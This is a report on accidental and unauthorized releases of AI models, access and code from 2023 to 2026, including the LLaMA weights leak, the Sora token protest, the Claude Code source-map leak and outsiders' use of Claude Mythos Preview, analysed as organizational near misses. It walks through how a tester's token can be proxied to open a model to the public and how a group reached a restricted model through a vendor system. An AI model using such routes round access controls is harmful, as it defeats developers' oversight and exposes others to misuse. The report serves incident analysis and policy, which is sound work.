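# Accidental and unauthorized releases of AI models and code as organizational near misses

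## What counts as an accidental or unauthorized release

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, accidentally included a source map in an update to its programming assistant Claude Code. A source map is a debugging file that links compressed code back to the readable original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on March 31, and within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), other people had copied the complete source code to several repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the update and called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", in a statement that The Hacker News (2026) reprinted.

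AI developers have lost control of models, access or code in similar ways several times since 2023. An **accidental release** occurs when a developer's own staff or systems mistakenly publish something the developer meant to keep private, as with Claude Code. An **unauthorized release** occurs when someone with legitimate access passes a model, access or code to people the developer had not approved. For example, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said in 2024 that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early use (VentureBeat, *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*). Theft is a separate category, in which an outsider with no right of access breaks in and takes the material.

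This report treats accidental and unauthorized releases separately from theft because they need different remedies. Preventing theft is a computer security problem of keeping adversaries out. Accidental and unauthorized releases pass through people and systems that the developer chose to trust, such as a packaging script, an approved researcher or a customer's employee, so stronger defenses against outsiders would do little to prevent them. They are organizational failures, and the remedies lie in who may publish, who receives a copy and who checks. Legislation does not always separate them from theft. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most capable models, listed theft, inadvertent release, unauthorized access and "escape" of a model's weights together in the version the governor first signed, according to the National Law Review's summary. A legislator worried about what a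 model could do in the wrong hands may care little how it got there, but someone trying to prevent the next release needs to know.

It is sometimes hard to tell a release from a break-in. When Meta's language model LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan in 2023, Futurism reasoned that the leaker was most likely someone with early access, since Meta had given the model only to such people. That inference is sensible, but an intruder could also have taken the file from an approved researcher's computer. Conversely, an accidental release can look like a break-in, because the person who finds an exposed file is often an outsider. Shou did not break into anything, and the source map counts as Anthropic's own release because Anthropic had already put it where anyone could download it.

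### What gets out, and how far a developer can recall it

The most serious loss is of the model weights, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone who has it run and modify the model. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, defines weights as internal values "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model". Meta had offered LLaMA under a gated release, in which a developer gives weights or access only to applicants it approves. Guzman (2023) observed in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that after the leak, anyone could download the model, tamper with it and use it for any purpose. 4chan users soon claimed to be running it on their own machines, according to Vice's *Facebook's powerful large language model leaks online*. A copy on someone else's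 computer keeps working indefinitely, and the developer cannot switch it off because it sends the developer no requests.

A leaked model loses value with age, though less quickly than one might expect. The model that leaked from Mistral and circulated under the name Miqu was an old one, according to Mensch. The leaked copy was also quantized, meaning that each number was stored in fewer bits so that the model needed less memory. Even so, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly published model, on most measures in the first tests by users. These informal tests do not settle how good the model was, but they do show that strangers could run it without Mistral's help.

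Leaked access is far easier to revoke than leaked weights. Developers often let testers use a model before its public release, normally through the developer's own servers. The tester receives a credential that lets a program send requests and get results back, but not the weights themselves. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that in November 2024 a group of artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator Sora published their access to it in protest at what they considered exploitation. They used their authentication tokens to build a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and demonstrations, where anyone could generate clips. According to Digital Trends, the page lasted about three hours before either Hugging Face or OpenAI cut it off.

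Revoking access can shut out uninvolved users, and it does not undo what people have already made. OpenAI apparently blocked every early-access user, as The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) noted, though most of them presumably had no part in the protest. Several visitors had already posted their clips on social media. That hardly matters for a video generator, but three hours of use might matter very much with a model that can find flaws in other people's software, and the user would keep the results.

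Source code and documents, like weights, cannot be recalled once others have copied them. By the time Anthropic removed the Claude Code package, users had already forked the code (copied it to their own accounts) more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, explained that the leak exposed the "harness", the software around the model that instructs it how to use other tools and supplies some of its guardrails. The harness does not contain the model, but competitors could study it to improve their own products. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Nolan consulted, was more worried that details of Anthropic's internal interfaces might help capable attackers work around its safeguards.

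Leaked documents expose even less. A few days before the Claude Code leak, a misconfigured content management system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, according to Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model*. The draft showed that Anthropic considered Mythos far ahead of other models in cyber capabilities, but it did not give readers access to the model.

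A developer can also make leaked code outdated by changing the interfaces it describes, but cannot alter copies of the weights. A code leak that includes working passwords or keys is an exception, because it also gives access to systems. Anthropic stated that the Claude Code package exposed no sensitive credentials. If it had, cancelling them would have been more urgent than tracking down the copies.

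### Near miss, blameless postmortem and just culture

A **near miss** is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, whether because a safeguard held or by luck. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into Mount Weather in Virginia, some 25 nautical miles short of Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. NASA, which runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation, says investigators discovered that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing at the same place on the same approach six weeks earlier. That near miss had revealed the danger without harming anyone. The crash led to calls for voluntary, confidential reporting, so that other crews would learn of the next near miss in time. Industries with long experience of serious hazards now routinely collect reports of near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues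 (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

A **blameless postmortem** is a written inquiry that looks for causes in processes and systems and does not punish the person who erred. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how Google's engineers deal with outages, traces the practice to healthcare and avionics. The approach assumes that everyone involved had good intentions and acted correctly on the information they had. This assumption is mainly practical, because people who expect punishment keep quiet about their mistakes, and then nobody fixes the causes. The accident report on Flight 514 took a somewhat similar approach. It attributed the crew's decision to descend to a chart that depicted the altitude restrictions inadequately and to confusion over air traffic terminology, problems that disciplining a pilot would not have corrected.

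A **just culture** is a policy under which an organization does not punish honest error but may punish recklessness and deliberate violation. In aviation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety events, defines it legally. It spares front-line staff punishment for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In Luxembourg, according to the Directorate of Civil Aviation's *Just Culture Body*, an employer may not sanction a worker for reporting a safety event, or for being named in someone else's report, unless the worker was grossly negligent or broke the rules on purpose. Staff can report violations of this protection to a dedicated body. Unlike a postmortem, which deals with one event, a just culture governs how an employer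 treats its people after any event. Its exception for deliberate acts covers a tester who publishes his access in protest, but not an engineer who misconfigures a package by mistake.

### Whether a harmless leak is a near miss

Some people who study these episodes call a leak a near miss if it has caused no visible harm, while others consider an irreversible leak a failure regardless of what follows. The label matters because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the definition of an incident affects what developers and regulators monitor, report and investigate.

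Much existing law counts an event as an incident only if it causes harm. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, which excludes near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable ("frontier") models, mentions the loss of weights, but only where it "results in death or bodily injury". If a frontier developer lost its weights today as Meta lost LLaMA's, the event would fall outside that clause until somebody was hurt. One argument for requiring harm is that outsiders can check whether injury or damage occurred, whereas almost any mistake might have led to something terrible if enough else had gone wrong. Calling a leak a "near miss" need not mean dismissing it.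 People in aviation value near misses because they can learn the same lessons from them as from accidents, without anyone dying.

The other view judges a release by whether it defeated the safeguard's purpose. Meta restricted LLaMA to approved users, so the restriction failed completely once anyone could download the file, even if every downloader turned out to be harmless. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, takes this view. Its clause on weights closely follows California's but omits the requirement of death or injury, so unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights is by itself a "critical safety incident". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, noted that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. New York, by contrast, added a harm requirement. Its RAISE Act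 as first signed counted an inadvertent release of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, adopts California's definition, including the condition of death or injury.

Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* treats releases and near misses separately. Evidence that weights have left the developer's control is reportable by itself. A separate clause covers serious harm that was reasonably likely and failed to occur only because of circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a user's lack of skill or of ill intent. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "near miss", which includes harm prevented by a safeguard as well as harm avoided by luck.

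Another complication is whose harm counts. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on the two Anthropic leaks of March 2026, *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks*. Its summary states that no direct harm has occurred, but the explanation beneath classifies the event as an incident with realized harm because the spread of the code violated Anthropic's intellectual property rights. Software generated both passages, and the OECD does not present them as its official view, so the entry carries little authority. The argument still has some basis, since the OECD's definition of an incident includes breaches of intellectual property law. But the harm it identifies is to the developer, while people who worry about leaked models are mostly worried about harm to others.

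Once an aircraft has narrowly cleared a mountain, that danger is over. Leaked weights remain a risk because the file stays usable and someone may find a new purpose for it next year, so "no harm" can only describe the time so far. The second view is therefore better for weights. The loss of control is a completed failure, and the event is a near miss only with respect to serious harm, and only provisionally. The Sora episode fits the ordinary meaning of "near miss" much better because cutting off access ended the exposure. Leaked code falls somewhere between the two, depending on how long the systems it describes stay in use.

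### The main episodes, 2023 to 2026

| Date | What got out | By whose act | How long exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of March 2023 | Weights of Meta's LLaMA (Guzman; Vice) | Probably someone with approved access; leaker not publicly identified (Futurism) | Permanently |
| January 2024 | Quantized weights of a Mistral model, "Miqu" (The Decoder) | Employee of an early-access customer (VentureBeat) | Permanently |
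| November 26, 2024 | Access to OpenAI's Sora (Goldman) | Volunteer testers, in protest | About three hours (Digital Trends) |
| February 2025 | Source code of an early version of Claude Code (Nolan) | Anthropic, by mistake | Until Anthropic removed it; length not reported |
| Late March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, including drafts about Claude Mythos (Techzine) | Anthropic, through a configuration error | Start unknown; closed after *Fortune* alerted the company |
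| March 30–31, 2026 | Claude Code source, about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines (*Inside Claude Code*) | Anthropic, through a packaging error | Package withdrawn promptly; copies beyond recall |

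## Giving weights to approved outsiders and the LLaMA leak

Researchers cannot retrain a model or examine its inner workings if they can only send it questions. They need the weights, so a developer that wants to support this research has to give them a file they can copy. In 2023, Meta shared LLaMA's weights with approved researchers while trying to keep them from the general public, but it lost control of them in about a week.

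### How the gated release worked

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24 in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The model came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train or run large language models, which had held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation, and that a smaller model that performed well would let more people study these problems. It invited applications from academic researchers, people affiliated with organizations in government, civil society and academia, and industry laboratories around the world. It promised to decide case by case but did not give its criteria.

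Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions on Meta's *LLaMA* page on GitHub, successful applicants received an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorizes the download. They pasted the link into a short script, which downloaded the model files.

Applicants also accepted a license. Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, in the copy on the website of the software company Wind River, grants a personal, revocable permission for non-commercial research. It rules out commercial, military and surveillance uses, and it ends automatically if the recipient breaks the terms. It does allow recipients to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for non-commercial research, provided that they attach the license and a copyright notice. If applicants accepted these terms, a professor who gave the files to a colleague for a joint project arguably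 complied, although the license was personal and she could not sublicense it. Posting the model on an anonymous message board is much harder to defend, because the poster cannot limit its use to research.

Neither the announcement nor the download instructions mention any technical barrier to copying, such as encryption that ties the files to one machine. A strong barrier would have been hard to reconcile with the purpose of the release, since a researcher who can read and alter every number in a file can generally also copy it. The deterrents to passing LLaMA on were therefore the license and perhaps the fear of being identified by Meta. Meta could revoke the license, but doing so would not delete the recipient's copy of the files.

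### From 4chan to everyone else

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that a user named "llamanon" posted LLaMA on 4chan's technology board on the evening of Thursday, March 2, Indian time, in a thread for people who try out role-playing chatbots. The post contained a torrent, which lets downloaders fetch pieces of a file from one another, so a developer has no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* date the post to Friday, March 3. Time zones do not explain the difference, because Thursday evening in India is still Thursday in the United States. On either date, Meta had been taking applications for about a week.

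Somebody then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's GitHub page through a pull request, the usual way for outsiders to suggest a change to a project's code. The request was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and included the link to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine read as a dig at the approval process. A second pull request offered another set of weights.

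Shawn Presser (2023), an independent AI researcher, told The Verge in an interview whose transcript he published that the torrent was slow at first and he expected to wait more than 16 hours. He looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working link to Meta's own servers. The link was many times faster than the torrent, and he told his followers about it. Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then copied everything to a storage service that does not charge for outgoing data, and ninety minutes later his download script pointed to the new copy. His announcement had drawn more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview on March 6, and he assumed that thousands of people had used the script. The four models totaled 219 gigabytes, according to the notes he published with the script.

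Meta's quick reaction made almost no difference. Cutting the link stopped downloads from Meta's servers, but the torrent was already circulating, and at least one person was willing to put time and effort into a replacement. Presser did not need to be an approved recipient or know one.

In the following days Meta sent takedown notices to some hosts of the model. When Vice asked about the leak, Meta did not deny it. The company conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. It would not tell The Verge whether the files were genuine or where they had come from. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched.

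### The "identifying code"

Analytics India Magazine also reported that the uploader had made a serious mistake by including a "unique identifier code", which Meta had supposedly put into the model to track down leakers. The magazine gave no source for this. If it were true, the code would have been a fingerprint, a hidden mark that differs for each recipient and shows whose copy leaked.

Presser's account suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the leaker may have shared the whole folder without removing the link. He found the link in a script among the torrent's files and took it to be the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. This fits Meta's instructions, which told recipients to paste their link into such a script. Meta was also able to shut the link off, which suggests that it was genuine.

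Presser inferred that Meta kept a list of which link it had sent to whom and could use it to find the leaker. He had no inside knowledge of Meta's records, and Meta has not publicly confirmed his explanation. There is also no good evidence that the weights themselves were marked. Di Ferrante's comparison is evidence against individual marks, because marked copies would not have matched exactly, but The Verge does not explain how closely he compared them.

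A download link in a script that accompanies the weights can identify only a careless leaker, because a careful one would delete it. To identify a careful leaker, a mark in the weights would have to survive deliberate attempts to remove it. The leaked link also worked for people other than the recipient, and it kept working after the torrent appeared. If Meta had made each link expire after one download, it would have avoided the embarrassment of serving its own leaked model, but it would not have stopped the torrent.

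### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

It takes only one recipient to make the weights public. Suppose that a developer gives them to *N* recipients, and that each recipient leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each keeps the file private with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

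If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and about 63% with 1,000.

| Chance that any one recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* for LLaMA. When *p* is small, the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *N*, so vetting that makes each recipient a tenth as likely to leak the weights reduces that chance about as much as approving a tenth as many people.

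Real recipients are not independent. Ten researchers in one laboratory may keep the files on the same badly protected server, in which case they will tend to leak together or not at all. For the same average *p*, this clustering makes at least one leak less likely than the formula implies. In the extreme case, where either everybody leaks or nobody does, the chance is *p*, however many recipients there are. Leaks that imitate the first one do not affect the chance of at least one leak.

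Other simplifications may matter more. The formula gives everyone the same *p*, but if one recipient in a group of 100 has a 20% chance of leaking and the rest 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 10% to about 28%. Finding that one person would help more than checking the other 99 again. A developer with thousands of applications also has less time for each, so *p* probably rises with *N*. *N* may also be larger than the number of people the developer approved, since LLaMA's license seems to have let recipients share copies for research. And *p* has to cover the whole time the recipient holds the file, and include the chance that someone breaks into the recipient's computer.

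A developer that plans to give the weights to hundreds of approved people should therefore assess the model as if it were publishing them. If it would be unwilling to publish the weights, it should approve far fewer people or keep the weights on its own servers.

### The case that the leak was dangerous

The Verge reported that Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, reacted to the news by predicting "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called it a terrible idea to make such models openly available. A company can refuse a fraudster's request or close his account only if he has to use the model on the company's servers.

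In June, U.S. senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), the chair and ranking member of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, developed the argument in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They wrote that the full model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably". For example, they said, OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender poses as someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA complied. They also argued that OpenAI could keep correcting its model as new abuses came to light, whereas criminals would always have LLaMA as it was.

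The senators' main charge was that Meta should have foreseen the leak. They found no sign that it had seriously assessed the risk before the release, and they asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what safeguards it had used against onward copying. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers and letting researchers use it there. The senators overstated their case when they called the distribution "unrestrained and permissive", since they had described the approval process about a page earlier. Their main charge doesn't depend on that phrase, though, because a developer shares responsibility for the public's access to a model if a leak was likely enough.

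Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more worried that the capabilities of these models were largely unknown. He wrote in his newsletter, quoted by CyberScoop, that each widely distributed model therefore added to the chance of somebody discovering a truly dangerous one. Anthropic competes with Meta and had a commercial interest in the outcome of this debate, but his argument is a serious one for any release that the developer cannot reverse, because testing before release can only find the dangers that testers think to look for.

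Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had a different complaint, which applies only to gated releases that fail. He told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to find a middle way between secrecy and openness and had ended up "in the worst place of all". Law-abiding members of the public still had no permission to use LLaMA, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

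### The case for wider access

Other researchers thought the leak would do more good than harm. Di Ferrante told The Verge that openly available systems were a net good because they kept companies such as OpenAI from becoming the only ones able to offer complex models. People outside those companies could now adapt LLaMA to their own purposes and look for its faults. Even the senators acknowledged that having the full model allows research and testing that are harder with a closed one, and that open models can help keep a few corporations from controlling AI. Some experts nonetheless saw the senators' letter as a threat to open-source AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

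This side's answer to Ladish was that similar warnings had mostly not come true so far. The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who observed that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, yet there did not seem to be any documented cases. They did not count cheating by students or websites full of AI-written spam, which they considered not intended to cause harm. Their observation is less reassuring to anyone who does count spam. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, similarly argued that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had done significantly more good than harm.

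This argument depends on how much the leak added to what wrongdoers could already do. The senators' own evidence complicates their case, because they wrote that people had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and financial fraud, which shows that fraudsters did not need LLaMA. LLaMA was also a raw model, not yet trained to hold a conversation. Di Ferrante thought that anyone used to setting up servers for complicated projects could get it running with time and good instructions, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, expected computing power to be the main constraint, since most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version.

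Presser put the optimistic view most strongly. He said in the interview that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. In the notes to his script, he recalled that people had said the same things about GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and that four years later no one cared about it. But he did not think this would hold forever, and wrote that giving such models to everybody might become dangerous within the next ten years.

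Biderman favored open models but did not approve of the leak. She feared that it would damage trust between companies and the academics with whom they share their work. She told The Verge that companies will find it harder to release anything if outsiders ignore the conditions of a release made in good faith. Honest applicants to the next gated release would then lose the most.

### What later evidence showed

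The hardware constraint weakened almost at once. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers compressed the smallest model during the first weekend to run on a single consumer graphics card. By March 5, a user quoted by Presser was running a quantized version of the largest model on a single rented data-center chip for $1.50 an hour. A month after the leak, Justine Tunney (2023) described improvements that made LLaMA load faster and respond sooner in llama.cpp, free software that volunteers had written to run it. This work supports the claim that wider access would produce useful research and engineering. It also removed much of the reassurance that ordinary people lacked the hardware to misuse the model.

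It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the leak. Tunney still told new users to request access from Meta, so at least some of the volunteers' work served people Meta had approved. Stanford University, the kind of applicant Meta had invited, had built a chatbot called Alpaca on LLaMA. Meta later released a successor, Llama 2, on broader terms, which gave the public authorized access to much of what the leak had provided.

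GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremism and technology, reported in June that 4chan users had altered LLaMA, and that screenshots showed the altered versions repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories about control of information and "world domination". GNET could not establish how the users had modified the model, but people outside Meta's approval process were clearly using it in a way that Meta had hoped to prevent.

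Another widely reported case, a chatbot on the messaging service Discord that produced racial slurs and ranked people by ethnicity, may not have resulted from the leak. Vice's *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a 'Based' Chatbot* presented it as a product of the leak, but according to *Runaway LLaMA*, its maker said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. If so, the case is evidence of the risk of giving out weights at all, even to people who have passed the developer's checks.

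None of this settles whether Ladish was right about spam and phishing. A fraudulent email does not normally reveal which model wrote it, so even a large increase would be hard to trace to LLaMA. The misuse that GNET and Vice described was offensive, but not nearly harmful enough to call the leak a disaster. That is some reassurance about models with LLaMA's abilities, but very little about much more capable ones, as Presser's caveat implies.

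More recent evidence for wider access comes from models whose developers published the weights on purpose. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face analyzed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines. Users who commented on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) quoted the company's explanation that, because of this, no attacker data or credentials had left its environment. A model on another company's servers could not have offered that advantage, but defenders can get it from a deliberately released model without a leak.

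### Weights on other companies' servers

A company can also give its weights to an outsider by paying another company to run its model. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, an intruder used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts and affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete models" probably means partly trained weights, though Fireworks did not use the word "weights". Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reported that in the second, intruders reached Fireworks's development machines through an outside cloud provider on October 24. One customer, the software company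 Notion, first heard of the breach on November 2, when it disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks. Four days later, Fireworks warned Notion that the attackers might already have seen customer data. These were thefts, not leaks by approved recipients. But a customer that uploads its own model to a host gives at least one other company a copy, and a second if the host rents machines from another provider. The customer should ask where the copies will be, who can reach them, and how soon the host must report a breach.

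## Lending access to unreleased models, with the Sora and Claude Mythos cases

A developer can let outsiders use a model without giving them its weights by keeping the model on its own servers. The senators asked Meta about this option after the LLaMA leak. After its draft announcement of Claude Mythos came to light, Anthropic called testing a model with a small group of early-access customers "standard practice across the industry", according to Mint's *Meet Claude Mythos*. The developer can withdraw access, but it first has to find out that the wrong people are using the model. When artists opened OpenAI's Sora to the public in November 2024, they announced it themselves, and OpenAI cut them off in about three hours. In April 2026, a few outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks before a journalist revealed it.

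### How a token lets strangers in

To lend access, a developer creates an account for each tester or organization and records which models the account may use. It then issues a token, a long secret string that a program sends with every request. The token works like a password, so the server normally accepts requests from anyone who has it. The developer can make a token expire after a few weeks, restrict it to one model, cap the number of requests per day, or refuse requests from unfamiliar network addresses, and the server enforces these limits automatically. Testers also agree to terms, which typically require them to keep what they see confidential and not to share their access, but the developer has to rely on them to comply.

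When a request arrives, the server must check whether the token is genuine and whose it is (authentication). It must also check whether that account may use the requested model (authorization). If the developer gets authorization wrong, someone with a genuine account can reach a model meant for other people.

A tester can open a model to the public without showing anyone the token:

1. The tester builds a small web page with a text box and stores the token in the page's private settings, on the server that hosts it.
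2. A visitor types a description, and the visitor's browser sends it to the host.
3. A program on the host attaches the token and forwards the request to the developer.
4. The developer's server accepts the token, runs the model and returns the result.
5. The page displays the result to the visitor, who has needed neither an account nor a token.

To the developer, the visitors' requests look like a sudden increase in one tester's activity. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and visitors cannot remove any filters or watermarks that the developer applies there. The developer can end the leak by revoking the token, which makes the next request fail. It can do this without help from the page's host and without knowing who the visitors are.

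### The Sora protest

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 but did not release it. In March, OpenAI's *Sora* (2024) described the company's work with artists, designers and filmmakers, and quoted some of them praising the model. By November, hundreds of artists had free access.

On Tuesday, November 26, a group of them calling themselves PR Puppets put up a page on Hugging Face that worked much as described above. The Decoder reported that Tibor Blaho, an AI developer who examined the page's code, found that it sent requests straight to OpenAI's interface with fixed credentials. The group did not publish the model itself. Its account page, Hugging Face's *PR Puppets*, listed one web application and no models or datasets. In a post reproduced in Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Sora was leaked in protest over allegations of 'art washing'* (2024), one user suggested that people duplicate the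 page but said a test copy had not worked. A copy would be expected to fail if the token was in the page's private settings, because the public code would not include it.

Visitors could generate high-definition clips of up to ten seconds. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's Sora video generator appears to have leaked* reported a long queue and said that most of the samples users had posted carried OpenAI's watermark, so at least one safeguard was still working. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), an account by one of the artists, put the total at 217 videos in three hours, which is at most about 36 minutes of footage.

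OpenAI, not Hugging Face, almost certainly ended the access. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this", and the artists added a line to their page saying that OpenAI had shut down early access for all artists. The page stayed online with their open letter, but visitors could no longer generate anything.

In their letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs, giving feedback and doing experimental work without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. OpenAI planned to screen a few of their films, chosen through a competition, but the artists considered this minimal compensation for the publicity OpenAI would get. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every clip before they could share it. They wrote that they had joined as testers and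 creative partners but now felt OpenAI was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was a useful tool for artists. They were not against AI in art, and they recommended several open-source video generators. They said they hoped OpenAI would become more open and support artists beyond publicity stunts.

OpenAI rejected the accusations. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told the Washington Post that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and helped the company prioritize features and safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. The company said that participation was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback or even use the tool. The Decoder reported that they only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private during development. OpenAI told Goldman that it had been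 glad to offer the artists free access and would keep supporting them through grants, events and other programs. It added that Sora was still a research preview and that the company was committed to making the model useful and safe.

These positions are partly compatible, because the artists did not claim that OpenAI had forced them to take part, and people can volunteer and later decide that they made a bad deal. OpenAI's reply is weaker on the approval of clips, which its statement to Goldman did not address. OpenAI may have required approval for confidentiality, since each published clip would reveal something about an unreleased product. The March article is some evidence of "art washing", because OpenAI used artists' enthusiasm in it to present Sora to the public. The article does not show that OpenAI suppressed criticism, and it acknowledged that the model needed many improvements.

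Around 20 artists out of about 300 testers joined the protest, and the other 280 or so lost their access because of it. The figure of 20 comes from Tech.co and from a Washington Post report relayed by OODA Loop, and the figure of 300 comes from the letter.

### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic lent it to selected organizations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) listed eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentioned around 40 further organizations. Tech Brew (2026) put the total at 40-plus.

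Two weeks later, on April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and on a person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The Next Web reported that the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access at that time, but the claim that access began on the day of the announcement depends more on the source and the documents.

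One member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor, and guessed where the model was. The word "leaked" in the title is misleading, since nobody reported that the weights had left Anthropic's control. *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (AFP, in Daily Sabah, 2026) adds that the group went through a computer system reserved for the small number of outside vendors that help Anthropic develop models. The access apparently did not come from any Glasswing partner.

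This makes the case harder to classify than Sora. If the contractor's worker was entitled to use Mythos and let the others in, it was an ordinary unauthorized release. But someone entitled to use the model would hardly have needed to guess where it was. If the worker's account was never meant to reach Mythos, the group's conduct was closer to a break-in, although it began with access that Anthropic or its contractor had granted. This would also suggest an authorization failure, in which a system let a genuine account use a model it was not authorized to use. The Next Web similarly argued that the group had exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those at a vendor.

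Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report that outsiders had used the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. This is only partly reassuring, because the main worry about Mythos was that somebody might use it against other people's software. Anthropic had not confirmed how long the access lasted or whether the group had found any vulnerabilities, according to The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic's Mythos AI System*.

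The group reportedly said it was merely curious. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group had used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. This may well be true, but the users had an interest in saying so, and only records of their requests could confirm it.

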